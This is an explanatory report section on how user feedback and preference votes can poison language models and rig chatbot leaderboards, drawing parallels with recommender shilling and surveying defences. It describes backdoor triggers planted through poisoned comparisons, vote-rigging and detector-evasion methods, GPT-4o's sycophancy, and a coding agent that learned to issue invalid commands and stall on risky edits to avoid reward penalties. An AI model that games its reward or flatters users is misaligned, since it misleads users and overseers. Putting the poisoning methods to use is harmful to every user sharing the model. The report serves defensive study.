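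People with unusual tastes get worse recommendations for a different reason. Suppose Alice is one of six documentary fans in MovieLens 100K. A random subset of 200 users that includes her will contain only one of the other five on average, and about 30% of such subsets will contain none. When PORE trains a copy on a subset with no other documentary fans, that copy can only use the majority's tastes to recommend films to her. Average precision would barely fall, since the other 937 users still get good recommendations.

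Under DSybil, the limit on bad recommendations is ten times as high for a reader whose good stories come from 50 scattered guides instead of five, or 12,000 in the earlier example. As Yu and colleagues point out, no recommender can help someone whose taste nobody shares, but many people fall between that extreme and the average reader. Yan and Van Roy's guarantee has a similar gap, because it assumes that Alice's ratings follow the pattern the honest data predicts. If they don't, a group of fakes might match her ratings better than the honest majority does, and be given more weight as she rates more.

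The Influence Limiter keeps a separate record for each recipient, so a documentary fan can have a lot of influence on the few people who share the interest and none on anybody else, provided the fan and those people have rated enough of the same films. *Provably Manipulation-Resistant Reputation Systems* goes further for a related problem, in which members of a community decide whether to interact with one another. It limits the damage from each malicious or incompetent member, and the guarantee holds for every group of honest users at once, including groups with incompatible tastes. The most each user can lose doesn't depend on how many users there are, so a small group isn't at a disadvantage just because the site is large.

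## How user feedback changes a language model, and how little can steer it

A recommender can limit one user's influence separately for each customer, but a language model usually serves everyone from a single set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If feedback from a few accounts changes the weights, it can change the answers that other people get, even people who have never rated anything. But a thumbs up passes through more stages than a star rating before it affects anyone, and some of these stages weaken its effect.

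### From a thumbs up to the weights

Companies differ in the details, but a user's judgement typically takes a route like this:

1. The service records the conversation, the answer and the user's reaction, such as a thumbs up or a choice between two answers.
2. The developer filters these records and selects a sample for training.
3. The developer fits a reward model, which predicts from the text of an answer how much people will like it.
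4. The language model writes answers to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
5. The developer tests the new version, often on a small share of users, and then releases it.

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta used conversations to train the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The conversations came mostly from users. Meta removed those that failed privacy or safety checks, pruned prompts that closely resembled others, and limited each character to 3% of the sample, however popular it was. Trained annotators, rather than users, then made most of the judgements by comparing alternative answers, and Meta built its main reward model from their choices.

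The standard way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each answer a score, r, and fits the scores to

P(a preferred to b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

If two answers have the same score, the predicted chance that someone prefers the first is 50%. If the first scores one point higher, the chance rises to 73%, and if it scores two points higher, to 88%.

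This method tolerates a lot of honest disagreement. In one of Meta's experiments, three annotators judged every pair. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen label per pair was right in about 71% of the unanimous cases, the same as a model trained only on unanimous labels. Random errors largely cancel out, but Eve's votes wouldn't because they are coordinated.

Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Kusaka, Saito and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment*, give the ideal result for a single prompt:

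π(a) = π₀(a) · exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

Here π₀(a) is the probability that the starting model gives answer a, τ sets the strength of the penalty, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. When τ is small, a small difference in score produces a large difference in behaviour.

Errors in the reward model also matter, because training reinforces whatever gets a high score. Meta's reward model for user traffic scored version 12's answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, but in a live test that version reduced active users' engagement by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues now treat a rate above 65% as a warning sign.

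Some developers skip the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and in theory it reaches the same optimum as training with a reward model. A related method, Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO), needs only a thumbs up or thumbs down on individual answers.

### Who trains on live feedback

Developers' own accounts show that several products learn from their users, in quite different ways.

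| Product | User reaction | How the developer uses it | Pace of new versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (April 2025) | Thumbs up or down | As one of several reward signals | Five major GPT-4o updates in about a year |
| Meta's AI characters | Thumbs up, or continuing the conversation | To help choose answers for fine-tuning | Fifteen versions in about 15 months |
| Cursor Tab | Accepting or rejecting a suggestion | Directly, as the reward | Every 1.5 to 2 hours |
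| Cursor Composer | Responses to the agent's work | Combined into a reward | Up to every five hours |

Cursor makes an AI code editor, and its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion has an expected reward of

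0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by showing only suggestions with at least a 25% chance of acceptance. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day. The version trained this way made 21% fewer suggestions than the previous one, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar system for Composer, Cursor's coding agent. In each cycle, Cursor turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from real use into reward signals, updates the model's weights, and tests the new version before release. In a live comparison, the new version's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

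Composer also shows how far a small flaw in the reward can shift a model, even without dishonest users. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the agent issued an invalid command to one of its tools. The model then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably have failed, because the discarded examples never lowered its reward. In another case, it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written.

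Meta was more cautious about its users' reactions. It trained separate models to predict whether an answer would get a thumbs up or keep the conversation going, but judged them unsuitable as direct rewards. Users often didn't react to an early clarifying question and then gave the final answer a thumbs up. This pattern favoured long answers over useful questions. Users also tended to react at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common.

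*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) is more optimistic. It uses "Love" reactions as a primary reward signal. Across ten earlier updates, the predicted rate of these reactions correlated with the live rate at 0.95. Even so, the paper recommends combining the signal with checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety, because the reactions mostly capture positive tone.

A third possibility is to train the model on the messages users write after its answers. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026), a follow-up message unrelated to the answer barely changed the model. An attacker would therefore have to write relevant replies, which takes more effort than clicking a button, although another language model could write them.

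Cursor describes its approach to training Tab as unusual, since most providers train on fixed data sets or paid labels and release a new model every few months. But users can also influence models that are trained less often. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings affected a ChatGPT model that had no hourly cycle like Tab's.

### How few votes can reverse a preference

Suppose 100 people have compared two answers, a and b, to a common question, and 60 of them preferred a. Eve wants b to win. Twenty fake votes would produce a tie, so she needs 21. On a rare question where the vote is 6 to 4, she needs only three. If the developer has a million votes in total, three votes are 0.0003% of the data.

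The table shows the results of applying the two formulas to these votes. The calculations assume that the reward model scores each question separately, that the starting model was equally likely to give a or b and never gave anything else, and that τ is 0.1.

| Votes for a | Votes for b | r(a) − r(b) | Chance that the trained model gives a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 60 | 61 | −0.02 | 46% |
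| 60 | 80 | −0.29 | 5% |
| 6 | 4 | 0.41 | 98% |
| 6 | 7 | −0.15 | 18% |

When 60% of votes favor an answer, training at this setting makes the model give that answer almost every time. A few votes that reverse a narrow majority can therefore greatly change how the model answers, whereas the same votes would only slightly change an average star rating.

If n honest people have voted and 60% prefer a, Eve needs 0.2n + 1 votes to reverse the majority. That number depends on how many people voted on this question, not on the developer's total number of votes. A new item in a recommender is similarly vulnerable because it has few ratings.

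This calculation assumes a separate tally for each question, but a real reward model scores text, so votes on thousands of related questions also affect the scores of answers to a rare one. If the model has learned from those votes to prefer accurate answers, three fake votes may have no visible effect. Chatbots also rarely give exactly the same answer twice, and votes on one wording affect the score of another only if the reward model treats the two as similar.

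Generalization can help an attacker too. Kusaka and colleagues derive upper and lower bounds on the fewest labels an attacker would have to flip to produce a chosen reward model. When the reward model has far fewer features than there are comparisons, the labels are partly redundant, and the same result may require far fewer flips than earlier attacks used. The bounds assume an attacker who can see the whole labelled data set, and an idealized version of training in which the attacker changes the probability of each label instead of flipping individual votes.

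### The sycophancy rollback of April 2025

The best-known change in a language model's behavior linked to user feedback involved no attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt two days later, then restored an earlier version of the model over about 24 hours.

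OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) tentatively attributes the model's sycophancy to several changes combined in one update, including fresher data, a different use of memory, and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but together they seem to have weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

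An invented example shows how that can happen. Suppose a blunt answer scores 1 point more than a flattering one on the main signal, but the flattering one scores 3 points more on predicted thumbs ratings. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the blunt answer leads by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. If its weight drops to 70%, the flattering answer leads by 0.9 − 0.7 = 0.2, even though users' opinions haven't changed.

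OpenAI's tests didn't reveal the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but users in a small live trial seemed to like it, and the company released the update. Such trials measured thumbs up and thumbs down, among other things, so the trial judged the model partly by the signal that the update had just added to its training. This made the trial a poor way to find out whether that signal was misleading.

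OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* also blames too much attention to short-term feedback, and says OpenAI will give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Meta's finding about flattery at the end of conversations makes this explanation more plausible. But OpenAI has not separated the effect of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from the effects of the other changes, so it's unclear how much of the shift the ratings caused.

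The case shows that ordinary feedback can push a widely used model in a direction its developer didn't want, but not that a small group could do the same. A large share of users probably like agreeable answers, whereas Eve would have to use fake votes to create that much agreement among users.

### Votes from one user

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a single user can change a model for everyone. The attacker has an ordinary account and controls only the prompts and the votes, since the model writes the answers. The attacker uses prompts that make the model about as likely to give a false answer as a normal one, and gives the false answer a thumbs up. The attacker hopes the model will later repeat it to people who ask a normal question.

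The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B-beta, a small open model, and checked the results on Qwen 2.5-7B, which is similar in size. In the main tests, they trained Zephyr with KTO on 2,000 examples, 200 of them from the attacker. They used a public preference data set to represent the feedback of honest users.

| What the votes promoted | Chosen in a multiple-choice test | Appeared in open-ended answers |
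|---|---|---|
| An invented animal | 51% to 65% | No effect |
| False financial news | 81% | No effect |
| Insecure code | 53% | 60% |

Before the attack, the model chose the invented animal 5% of the time and the false news 34% of the time. Its score on a short test of general knowledge hardly changed after the attack, so a developer who checked only for a loss of ability would have missed it.

The multiple-choice questions had two options, so a model guessing at random would pick the false one half the time. The 51% result for the invented animal means the model no longer favors the true answer, but doesn't reliably pick the false one either. The 81% result for the false news is stronger evidence because it is well above chance.

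The attack mostly failed on open-ended answers, which are closer to how people use a chatbot. When attackers supplied up to 40% of a training set of up to 5,000 examples, the model went back to its original answers about the animal and the news. When they supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, false content appeared in 16% of answers. The exception was insecure code, which appeared in 60% of answers with only 200 examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model favour something it already knows how to do than to replace its knowledge with a new claim.

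The training method also mattered more than the paper's conclusion implies. The paper describes the results under DPO as comparable to those under KTO, but the attack had a much weaker effect under DPO, where the invented animal appeared in only about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open-ended ones.

One person could cast 200 votes in a day, but it would be harder to make those votes a tenth of the training data, as they were in the experiment. In a more demanding test, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones still led the model to choose the false news 73% of the time. A large service could have millions of votes, and this experiment doesn't show whether 100 would still matter there. The poisoned prompts also resembled one another, so a pruning step like Meta's might remove most of them before training.

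If an attack does begin to influence the model, honest users might strengthen the effect. A vote records which answer someone preferred but not why, and the answers usually come from the model being trained. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) explains what happens if a model's better answers also happen to contain a particular keyword. People vote for the quality, the reward model learns to favour the keyword as well, and reinforcement learning makes the keyword more common. If a model mentioned Eve's book mostly in its good answers, users with no interest in the book could promote it by voting for those answers.

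### A corrupted reward model doesn't always corrupt the language model

Earlier experiments gave attackers more access than an ordinary user has. In *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023), the attacker is an annotator who tries to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a secret trigger. The trigger is meant to make the model give harmful answers that it would otherwise refuse.

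The attacker adds the trigger to some prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. Rando and Tramèr simulated this in a public data set of about 42,500 comparisons. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters (adjustable weights) scored the safe answer above the harmful one, and whether the backdoor survived reinforcement learning.

| Comparisons poisoned | Approximate number | Safe answer preferred, no trigger | Safe answer preferred, with trigger | Backdoor in the trained model |
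|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 73% | 73% | No |
| 1% | 425 | 75% | 42% | No |
| 4% | 1,700 | 74% | 30% | No |
| 5% | 2,100 | 74% | 28% | Yes |
| 10% | 4,250 | 74% | 27% | Yes, stronger |

Poisoning 0.5% of the comparisons (212 of them) lowered the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% on prompts with the trigger. Changing the language model took about ten times as many poisoned comparisons, or roughly 5%. Results were similar for models with 13 billion parameters. Rando and Tramèr doubted that an attacker could control 5% of the data in practice.

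Reinforcement learning is harder to poison partly because it can reward only the answers that the model writes. A real training run would almost never produce an answer that the starting model gives once in a million times, so a high score for that answer would have almost no effect. In the ideal formula, by contrast, the same answer could become as likely as the model's usual one. With τ at 0.1, it would need to score 1.4 points higher, which corresponds to about 80% of voters preferring it. More poisoned data helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident and by putting the trigger into more of the reinforcement learning prompts.

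This may also explain why GPT-4o became flattering so easily. Language models already give agreeable answers often, so training has many to reward. The success with insecure code in *LLM Hypnosis* fits the same pattern, although that experiment used KTO, which has no separate reward model.

In arriving at the 5% figure, Rando and Tramèr made two assumptions that favour the attacker: that nobody checked the labels, and that the developer reused the same prompts for reinforcement learning. But the attacker needed only 3% when seeking harmful answers on a single topic, or when the developer ran reinforcement learning twice over the data, although the backdoor was weaker in the second case.

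*Best-of-Venom* (2024) included a data set built from an online community's up- and down-votes, which are close to the feedback a recommender uses. In an experiment on another data set, the attacker added 2,000 poisoned comparisons, or 4.6% of the total. That experiment does not show what votes alone can do, because the attacker also poisoned 2.3% of the examples for ordinary fine-tuning.

Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonBench*, tested 22 models in eight scenarios. In one type of attack, poisoned preferences make a model insert chosen content into its answers. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) gives a brand or a political figure as examples of such content, which makes this type of attack the nearest equivalent of a push attack. In the PoisonBench tests, larger models weren't consistently more resistant. The effect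 had a log-linear relationship with the share of poisoned data, so a small increase in that share could produce a disproportionately large change.

Other studies found a much lower threshold than 5% for trained models. According to *SAFER* (2025), Pathmanathan and colleagues planted harmful backdoors under DPO by poisoning 0.5% of the preference data, and Wu and colleagues manipulated models by flipping 0.3% of the labels. Rando and Tramèr also needed 0.5% to poison a reward model alone. That match makes sense if reinforcement learning, which DPO leaves out, is what made their trained models harder to poison. But the studies used different models and attacks, and the weak DPO results in *LLM Hypnosis* are a reason not to assume that DPO is easy to poison in general.

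*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (October 2026) compares reward models and language models trained on the same 1,000 pairs, which favoured harmful advice on subjects such as medicine and personal finance. On 799 new pairs, the reward models preferred the harmful answer far more often than any of the language models did. The language models had learned from the pairs directly, so reinforcement learning can't be the whole reason for the gap. Reward models may be easier to shift. Because all 1,000 pairs favoured harm, the experiment doesn't show how many honest votes would have protected either kind of model.

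Once a behaviour is in a model, later preference training may not remove it. *Thought-Transfer* (2026) poisoned the reasoning examples used to train a small model, then applied DPO with 10,000 clean mathematics examples. The attack succeeded less often afterwards but still worked more than half the time, and the model's ordinary test scores also fell.

### When a fixed number of examples is enough

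As few as 250 documents planted in a language model's pretraining data, before any user feedback, can teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested models trained from scratch with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and found that 250 documents were enough at every size, while 100 were not.

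The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, so the 250 poisoned documents made up only 0.00016% of its training data, compared with 0.0035% for the smallest. An attacker who assumes that poisoning takes a fixed percentage of the training data would therefore greatly overestimate how many documents it takes to poison a large model.

Souly and colleagues found the same pattern in fine-tuning, where they taught a model with 8 billion parameters to answer harmful requests after a trigger. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples when there were 100,000 clean examples as when there were 1,000. Further training on clean text gradually weakened a different backdoor, but they didn't test whether any backdoor planted in the early training text would survive realistic safety training.

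Votes differ from planted documents, so we can't conclude that 250 fake votes could steer any chatbot. A voter can only choose among answers the model has already given, whereas someone who plants a document writes the exact text the model will learn from. The vote may then have to pass through a reward model and reinforcement learning.

Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that, with this route, the share of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples. When they ran reinforcement learning twice with 3% of the data poisoned, the model saw more poisoned prompts in total than in a single run at 5%, yet the backdoor was weaker. This evidence is weak, because it is one comparison and the model may learn less from repeated examples than from new ones. Hillel and colleagues, using KTO, found instead that the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share.

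A secret trigger also doesn't appear in honest data, so extra clean text doesn't contradict what the attacker teaches. The rare symbol that Hardt and colleagues' workers added to their résumés is similar. In the fine-tuning experiment, the 100,000 clean examples were ordinary harmless requests. The researchers kept the number of examples in which the model refused a harmful request equal to the number of poisoned ones, so refusals never outnumbered the poisoned examples.

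The same is true of *LLM Hypnosis*, which diluted the false financial news with general feedback. The paper describes this feedback as largely unrelated to the attack and therefore unable to cancel it. Neither experiment resembles a vote on a common question, where honest people also judge the answers that Eve wants to change.

If votes are simply counted, 250 fake votes could reverse a 60–40 preference among up to 1,245 honest voters. With 100,000 honest votes, Eve would need 20,001. The number of fake votes needed grows with the number of honest votes on a subject, so a fixed number of accounts may be enough for an obscure subject even on a very large service. To test this on a real reward model, researchers would have to hold the fake votes constant and add honest votes on the same question.

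## Which recommender defences carry over to feedback training

A defence designed for star ratings may fail on chatbot feedback if it depends on something chatbots lack, such as a fixed catalogue of items. The table compares the two systems.

| | Recommender | Language model trained on feedback |
|---|---|---|
| What one account contributes | Ratings of items in a shared catalogue | Votes on answers to its own prompts |
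| What an attacker targets | An item's place in recommendation lists | A claim, a product mention or a habit in the model's answers |
| Who chooses the questions | The operator, through the catalogue | Usually the user, who can write any prompt |
| Who gets the changed output | Some people more than others | Potentially everyone, since they share one set of weights |
| How far a change spreads | Mostly to the target and its competitors | To any answer that the model treats as similar |
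| Whether later outcomes reveal bad raters | Sometimes, when the recipient rates the same item | Rarely, because few people see the same answer |

Group detection works less well in feedback training because there is no catalogue. CopyCatch finds accounts that like the same Pages, but if Eve uses 50 accounts to promote her book in 50 conversations, no two of them vote on the same text. To link the accounts, the operator first has to notice that all 50 answers mention the same book.

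Limiting an account's influence by its track record is also harder. The Influence Limiter compares each account's rating with what Alice later thinks of the same item, but Alice will probably never see the answer that Eve's account rated. A developer could include some questions with known answers and trust the accounts that get them right. But Eve could earn that trust by voting honestly on arithmetic, then use it when voting on book recommendations, where there is no known correct answer.

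### Rigging a chatbot leaderboard

Public voting on chatbots is the closest available test, because strangers write the prompts and cast the votes. On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a visitor sees answers from two unnamed models, picks the better one, and then learns which models wrote them. The site fits one Bradley–Terry score per model to all the votes and ranks the models by score. According to Arena's *How It Works*, the site also shares some of this feedback with developers to help them improve their models, so a fake vote could end up in training data.

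An attacker who wants to promote one model has to recognize its answers. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025) used simple classifiers to identify models from the words in their answers. With well-chosen prompts, the classifiers were right more than 95% of the time for most models. The researchers then simulated attacks on a copy of the site's records of 1.67 million votes. In the table, a battle is one prompt answered by two models.

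| Target model | Change in rank | Fake votes | Battles started | Fake votes relative to the target's existing votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (experimental version) | 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 | 3.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 | 6.6% |
| LLaMA-13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 | 15.6% |

The attacker votes only when the target seems to be one of the two models in a battle. With 129 models, that happens in about 2/129, or 1.6%, of battles, so the attack needs far more battles than votes. LLaMA-13B needed the fewest fake votes because it had only 2,443 honest ones, much as an obscure film is easier to push than a famous one.

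*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker can also use the other 98% of battles, in which the target model doesn't appear. If the target is just behind a rival, a vote for a third model over the rival lowers the rival's score and may let the target overtake it. With 20,000 rigged battles, about 1.2% of the total, this method raised a target by around ten places, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on the target. The target rose five or six places even when it never appeared in a rigged battle.

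Those results assume the attacker always knows which models are answering. In a more realistic test with 25 models and a trained classifier, the average gain was about five places for an attacker with the full voting history and about three for one who knew only the public scores.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can raise a model's ranking with honest votes. Models differ in which languages and subjects they handle well, so the attacker can ask questions that suit the target. This attack needs no classifier, and a detector that looks for dishonest votes would miss it. In a data set of about 100,000 votes, adding up to 10,000 votes on Hungarian prompts moved one model, Reka Core, from 33rd to 18th place. Some models moved after only 500 extra votes.

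The study also suggests that an attacker needs a roughly fixed share of the votes rather than a fixed number. Gaining two or three places took false votes amounting to less than 2% of the total, and the number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the data set. Arena's text leaderboard has more than five million votes, so 2% would be more than 100,000. A larger leaderboard is harder to rig, at least for models that already have many votes. A reward model may behave differently because it scores text instead of keeping one number per competitor.

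Close rankings are a special case because a few votes can change them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena by deleting 0.003% of the votes. They picked the most influential votes using the whole data set, so the figure doesn't estimate how many votes an attacker would need, but it does show how little separated the leading models. Rankings from MT-bench were less sensitive to deletions. The researchers think this is probably because MT-bench used expert raters and carefully constructed prompts, although they also found that sensitivity depends on the gap between the models' scores.

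All of these attacks were simulations. When Huang, Nasr and colleagues published their study in January 2025, the site's operators said they weren't aware of any real attempt to manipulate the leaderboard.

### What login, rate limits and anomaly detection add to the cost

Huang, Nasr and colleagues worked with the operators on defences and estimated an attacker's bill as

cost = accounts × price per account + actions × price per action + cost of the classifiers

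Without defences, an attacker needs only one account and about $440 for the classifiers. Login requirements make each account more expensive, rate limits increase the number of accounts needed, and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to stop bots) make each action more expensive.

Suppose each account costs $1 and can start 100 battles, and a solving service charges a fifth of a cent per CAPTCHA. Moving Gemini from second to first place takes 45,000 battles, which would cost $450 for accounts, $90 for CAPTCHAs and $440 for the classifiers, or $980 in total. These prices are invented, but they suggest that such measures would deter a prankster more than a company selling a model.

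Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimate that refusing to count repeated prompts would make the same attack much more expensive, at about $2.20 per action or $99,000 in total, but they assume that every new prompt needs its own classifier. Min and colleagues trained a single classifier to tell 25 models apart, and it was right 79% of the time on new prompts. It needed 4,000 answers from each model, which would cost at most $256 at the prices and answer lengths that Huang, Nasr and colleagues used. A model's owner could do even better by putting a hidden watermark in the model's answers.

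Huang, Nasr and colleagues tested anomaly detection by comparing each user's votes with the usual pattern and flagging users if an honest person would have had less than a 1% chance of voting as they did. This caught attackers who voted at random in battles without the target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in these battles, since their votes looked normal. The operator could publish slightly altered scores so that anyone who copies them stands out. Larger alterations catch more attackers but also put more models in the wrong place on the public leaderboard.

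Min and colleagues then showed that an attacker can easily adapt. When about 20% of the rigged votes followed the normal pattern, the detection rate fell to 20%, while the attack lost less than 15% of its gain. Williams found something similar for shilling, where a little noise in the ratings hid fake profiles and barely weakened them. Min and colleagues' method based on public scores was hard to detect even without any disguise.

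The test also has little data on each user. The 1.67 million votes came from 477,322 users, an average of 3.5 each, and three or four votes don't show a user's taste clearly. Even a perfectly calibrated 1% threshold would flag about 4,800 honest users. An attacker who kept every account to that average would need nearly 13,000 accounts to move Gemini up one place. Making accounts harder to obtain and limiting their activity would therefore help more than analyzing each account's votes.

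### What the operator has changed since

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records several changes to how the company handles votes. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically anomalous patterns, though it did not announce how many votes this affected. In January 2026 it started applying its filters more consistently and extended the removal of duplicate votes to its image and video leaderboards. Since March 2026, only the person who wrote a video prompt can vote on the results. Before then, members of a public chat server could vote on results from other people's prompts.

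In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that it inserts into ordinary one-to-one chats. Those chats require an account, according to Arena (2026), so the change probably raised the share of votes from logged-in users. But visitors could still use other parts of the site without logging in, under lower rate limits. Arena tells users in its *FAQ* that they can cast as many votes as they like.

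New models are probably still the easiest targets. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes before it appears on the leaderboard, and the site may show new models more often than others. If a model has just reached the minimum, 100 fake votes are 10% of its total. The extra exposure also lets an attacker find it in fewer battles. Arena releases only a fraction of its voting data, which hinders an attacker who needs the full history but not one who uses the public scores.

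TTS Arena, a site that compares speech models, is stricter. It requires accounts to be at least 30 days old and counts only votes on sentences from its own pool, so an attacker can't use their own prompts to favour one model. This also means the ranking doesn't measure how well the models read sentences that users supply.

### Defences for preference data

A developer training a model has to protect the training data as well as the ranking. The table summarizes four approaches.

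| Defence | Guarantee | Assumption | Price in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering unreliable raters | None against attackers who imitate honest voters | Dishonest raters vote differently from honest ones | Loses honest raters with unusual views |
| Limits per account | n fake accounts supply at most n times the limit | Accounts are hard to obtain | Loses data from honest people who vote a lot |
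| Corruption-robust learning | Bounded damage if at most a share ε of comparisons is false | The developer knows ε, and the data cover enough of the possible behaviour | Discards some honest minority votes |
| Strategyproof aggregation | No rater gains by lying | Each person has one account | With k raters, k times worse than the best policy |

Limits per account are the simplest defence to apply. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* cast 200 votes, which would take 40 accounts if the developer used at most five votes from each. The limit has to apply to the final training sample, because a developer who selects 2,000 votes from a million could still end up with many from one account.

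Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, proved bounds for an attacker who can see all the comparisons and change a share ε of them in any way. Their method fits a reward model to the comparisons that are easiest to believe:

1. Fit scores to the comparisons.
2. Work out how likely each comparison is under those scores, and set aside the least likely share ε.
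3. Fit the scores again to the rest, and repeat until the fit stops improving.

The method then considers all the reward models that are reasonably consistent with the data, and chooses the policy that does best in the worst case among them. (It also cleans the data before the fitting, because the attacker may have altered the answers as well as the votes.)

Steps 1 to 3 work well where honest people agree. Suppose 95 people prefer answer a and 5 prefer b, and Eve adds 21 votes for b, making the count 95 to 26. The method discards the 21 least likely votes, all of them for b, which restores the count to 95 to 5. But if the honest vote was 60 to 40, Eve's 21 votes put b ahead by 61 to 60. Votes for a are now less likely, so the method discards 21 of them and b leads by 61 to 39. Robust matrix factorization has the same weakness when fake ratings outnumber honest ones. A real reward model would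 learn from many questions at once, which might help if honest votes on related questions favour a.

The guarantee depends heavily on how well the data cover the behaviour a policy might choose. With the best coverage, the possible loss shrinks almost in proportion to the false share, ε. Under weaker assumptions it shrinks with the square root or even the fourth root of ε, so halving the loss means cutting ε to a quarter or a sixteenth of its value.

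The bound also grows with the number of features, d, that describe an answer. In one version, for a single decision, it grows as √ε × d^1.5. If ε is 1% and d is 1,000, this gives about 3,200, ignoring constants, while the largest reward the model allows is √1,000, or about 32. The proof therefore gives no useful guarantee for a language model of realistic size. The method might still work in practice, but it would take experiments to find out.

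In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) consider raters who are real people but exaggerate to get their way. They show that with existing methods, one such rater among k can cause substantial misalignment. They also prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one where nobody can gain by misreporting, must do k times worse than the best policy.

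They therefore propose a compromise, the pessimistic median. It is approximately strategyproof, and its policy approaches the best one as the numbers of raters and samples grow, provided the data have good enough coverage. To see why a median helps, suppose five people score an answer 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The mean is 3.4 and the median is 3. If the last person raises the 5 to 20, the mean rises to 6.4, but the median stays at 3.

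A median doesn't protect against Sybil accounts, though. If Eve adds six accounts that all give a 20, they outnumber the five people and the median becomes 20. Strategyproof methods deal with dishonest individuals, but a shilling attack relies on one person passing for many, so a developer would have to prevent fake accounts first.

### The case for the precedent

Three features of recommender attacks recur with language models: open accounts, thinly covered targets and attackers who adapt.

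Anyone can open an account and rate a film on a recommender system or an answer in a chat. Shilling attacks are a better precedent for Cursor Tab, which learns directly from its users' reactions, than for Meta's AI characters, which learned mostly from trained annotators.

The evidence is fairly good for thinly covered targets. LLaMA-13B needed far fewer fake votes than the leading models. *LLM Hypnosis* succeeded with false news that the honest votes barely covered, though mainly in multiple-choice tests of small models.

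The best-supported finding is that attackers can adapt, since different researchers have found this in both fields. Detectors for shilling and for rigged votes caught the attacks they were designed for but missed slightly modified versions. A developer who tests a filter only on known attacks will therefore overestimate how well it works.

### The case against it

Developers have more control over training than a recommender's operator usually has over incoming ratings. They can choose which feedback to use, limit how far the model moves from its starting point, and test the model before releasing it.

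Choosing the data is probably the most valuable of these defences. If paid annotators compare answers to prompts that the developer selected, a stranger has little influence. The sturdier rankings from MT-bench are consistent with this, though they don't prove it. But expert judgements are expensive, and live feedback is useful because it shows what users want. Using more of it also gives attackers more influence.

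The limit on drift protects well against bizarre answers but poorly against Eve's book, if the model already recommends it now and then. In the ideal formula for training with a penalty, with τ at 0.1, training multiplies the odds of an answer that scores half a point above its alternative (about 62% of voters prefer it) by e⁵, or about 148. If the starting model gave that answer 1% of the time, the trained model gives it 60% of the time. If the starting model gave it once in a million times, the trained model still gives it only about 148 times in a million.

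Average drift can also hide a large change on a few prompts. Raising one answer's probability from 1% to 99% produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 4.5 for that prompt. If the prompt is one of 10,000 and nothing else changes, the average rises by only 0.00045. Yan and Van Roy's bound on recommenders has the same limitation.

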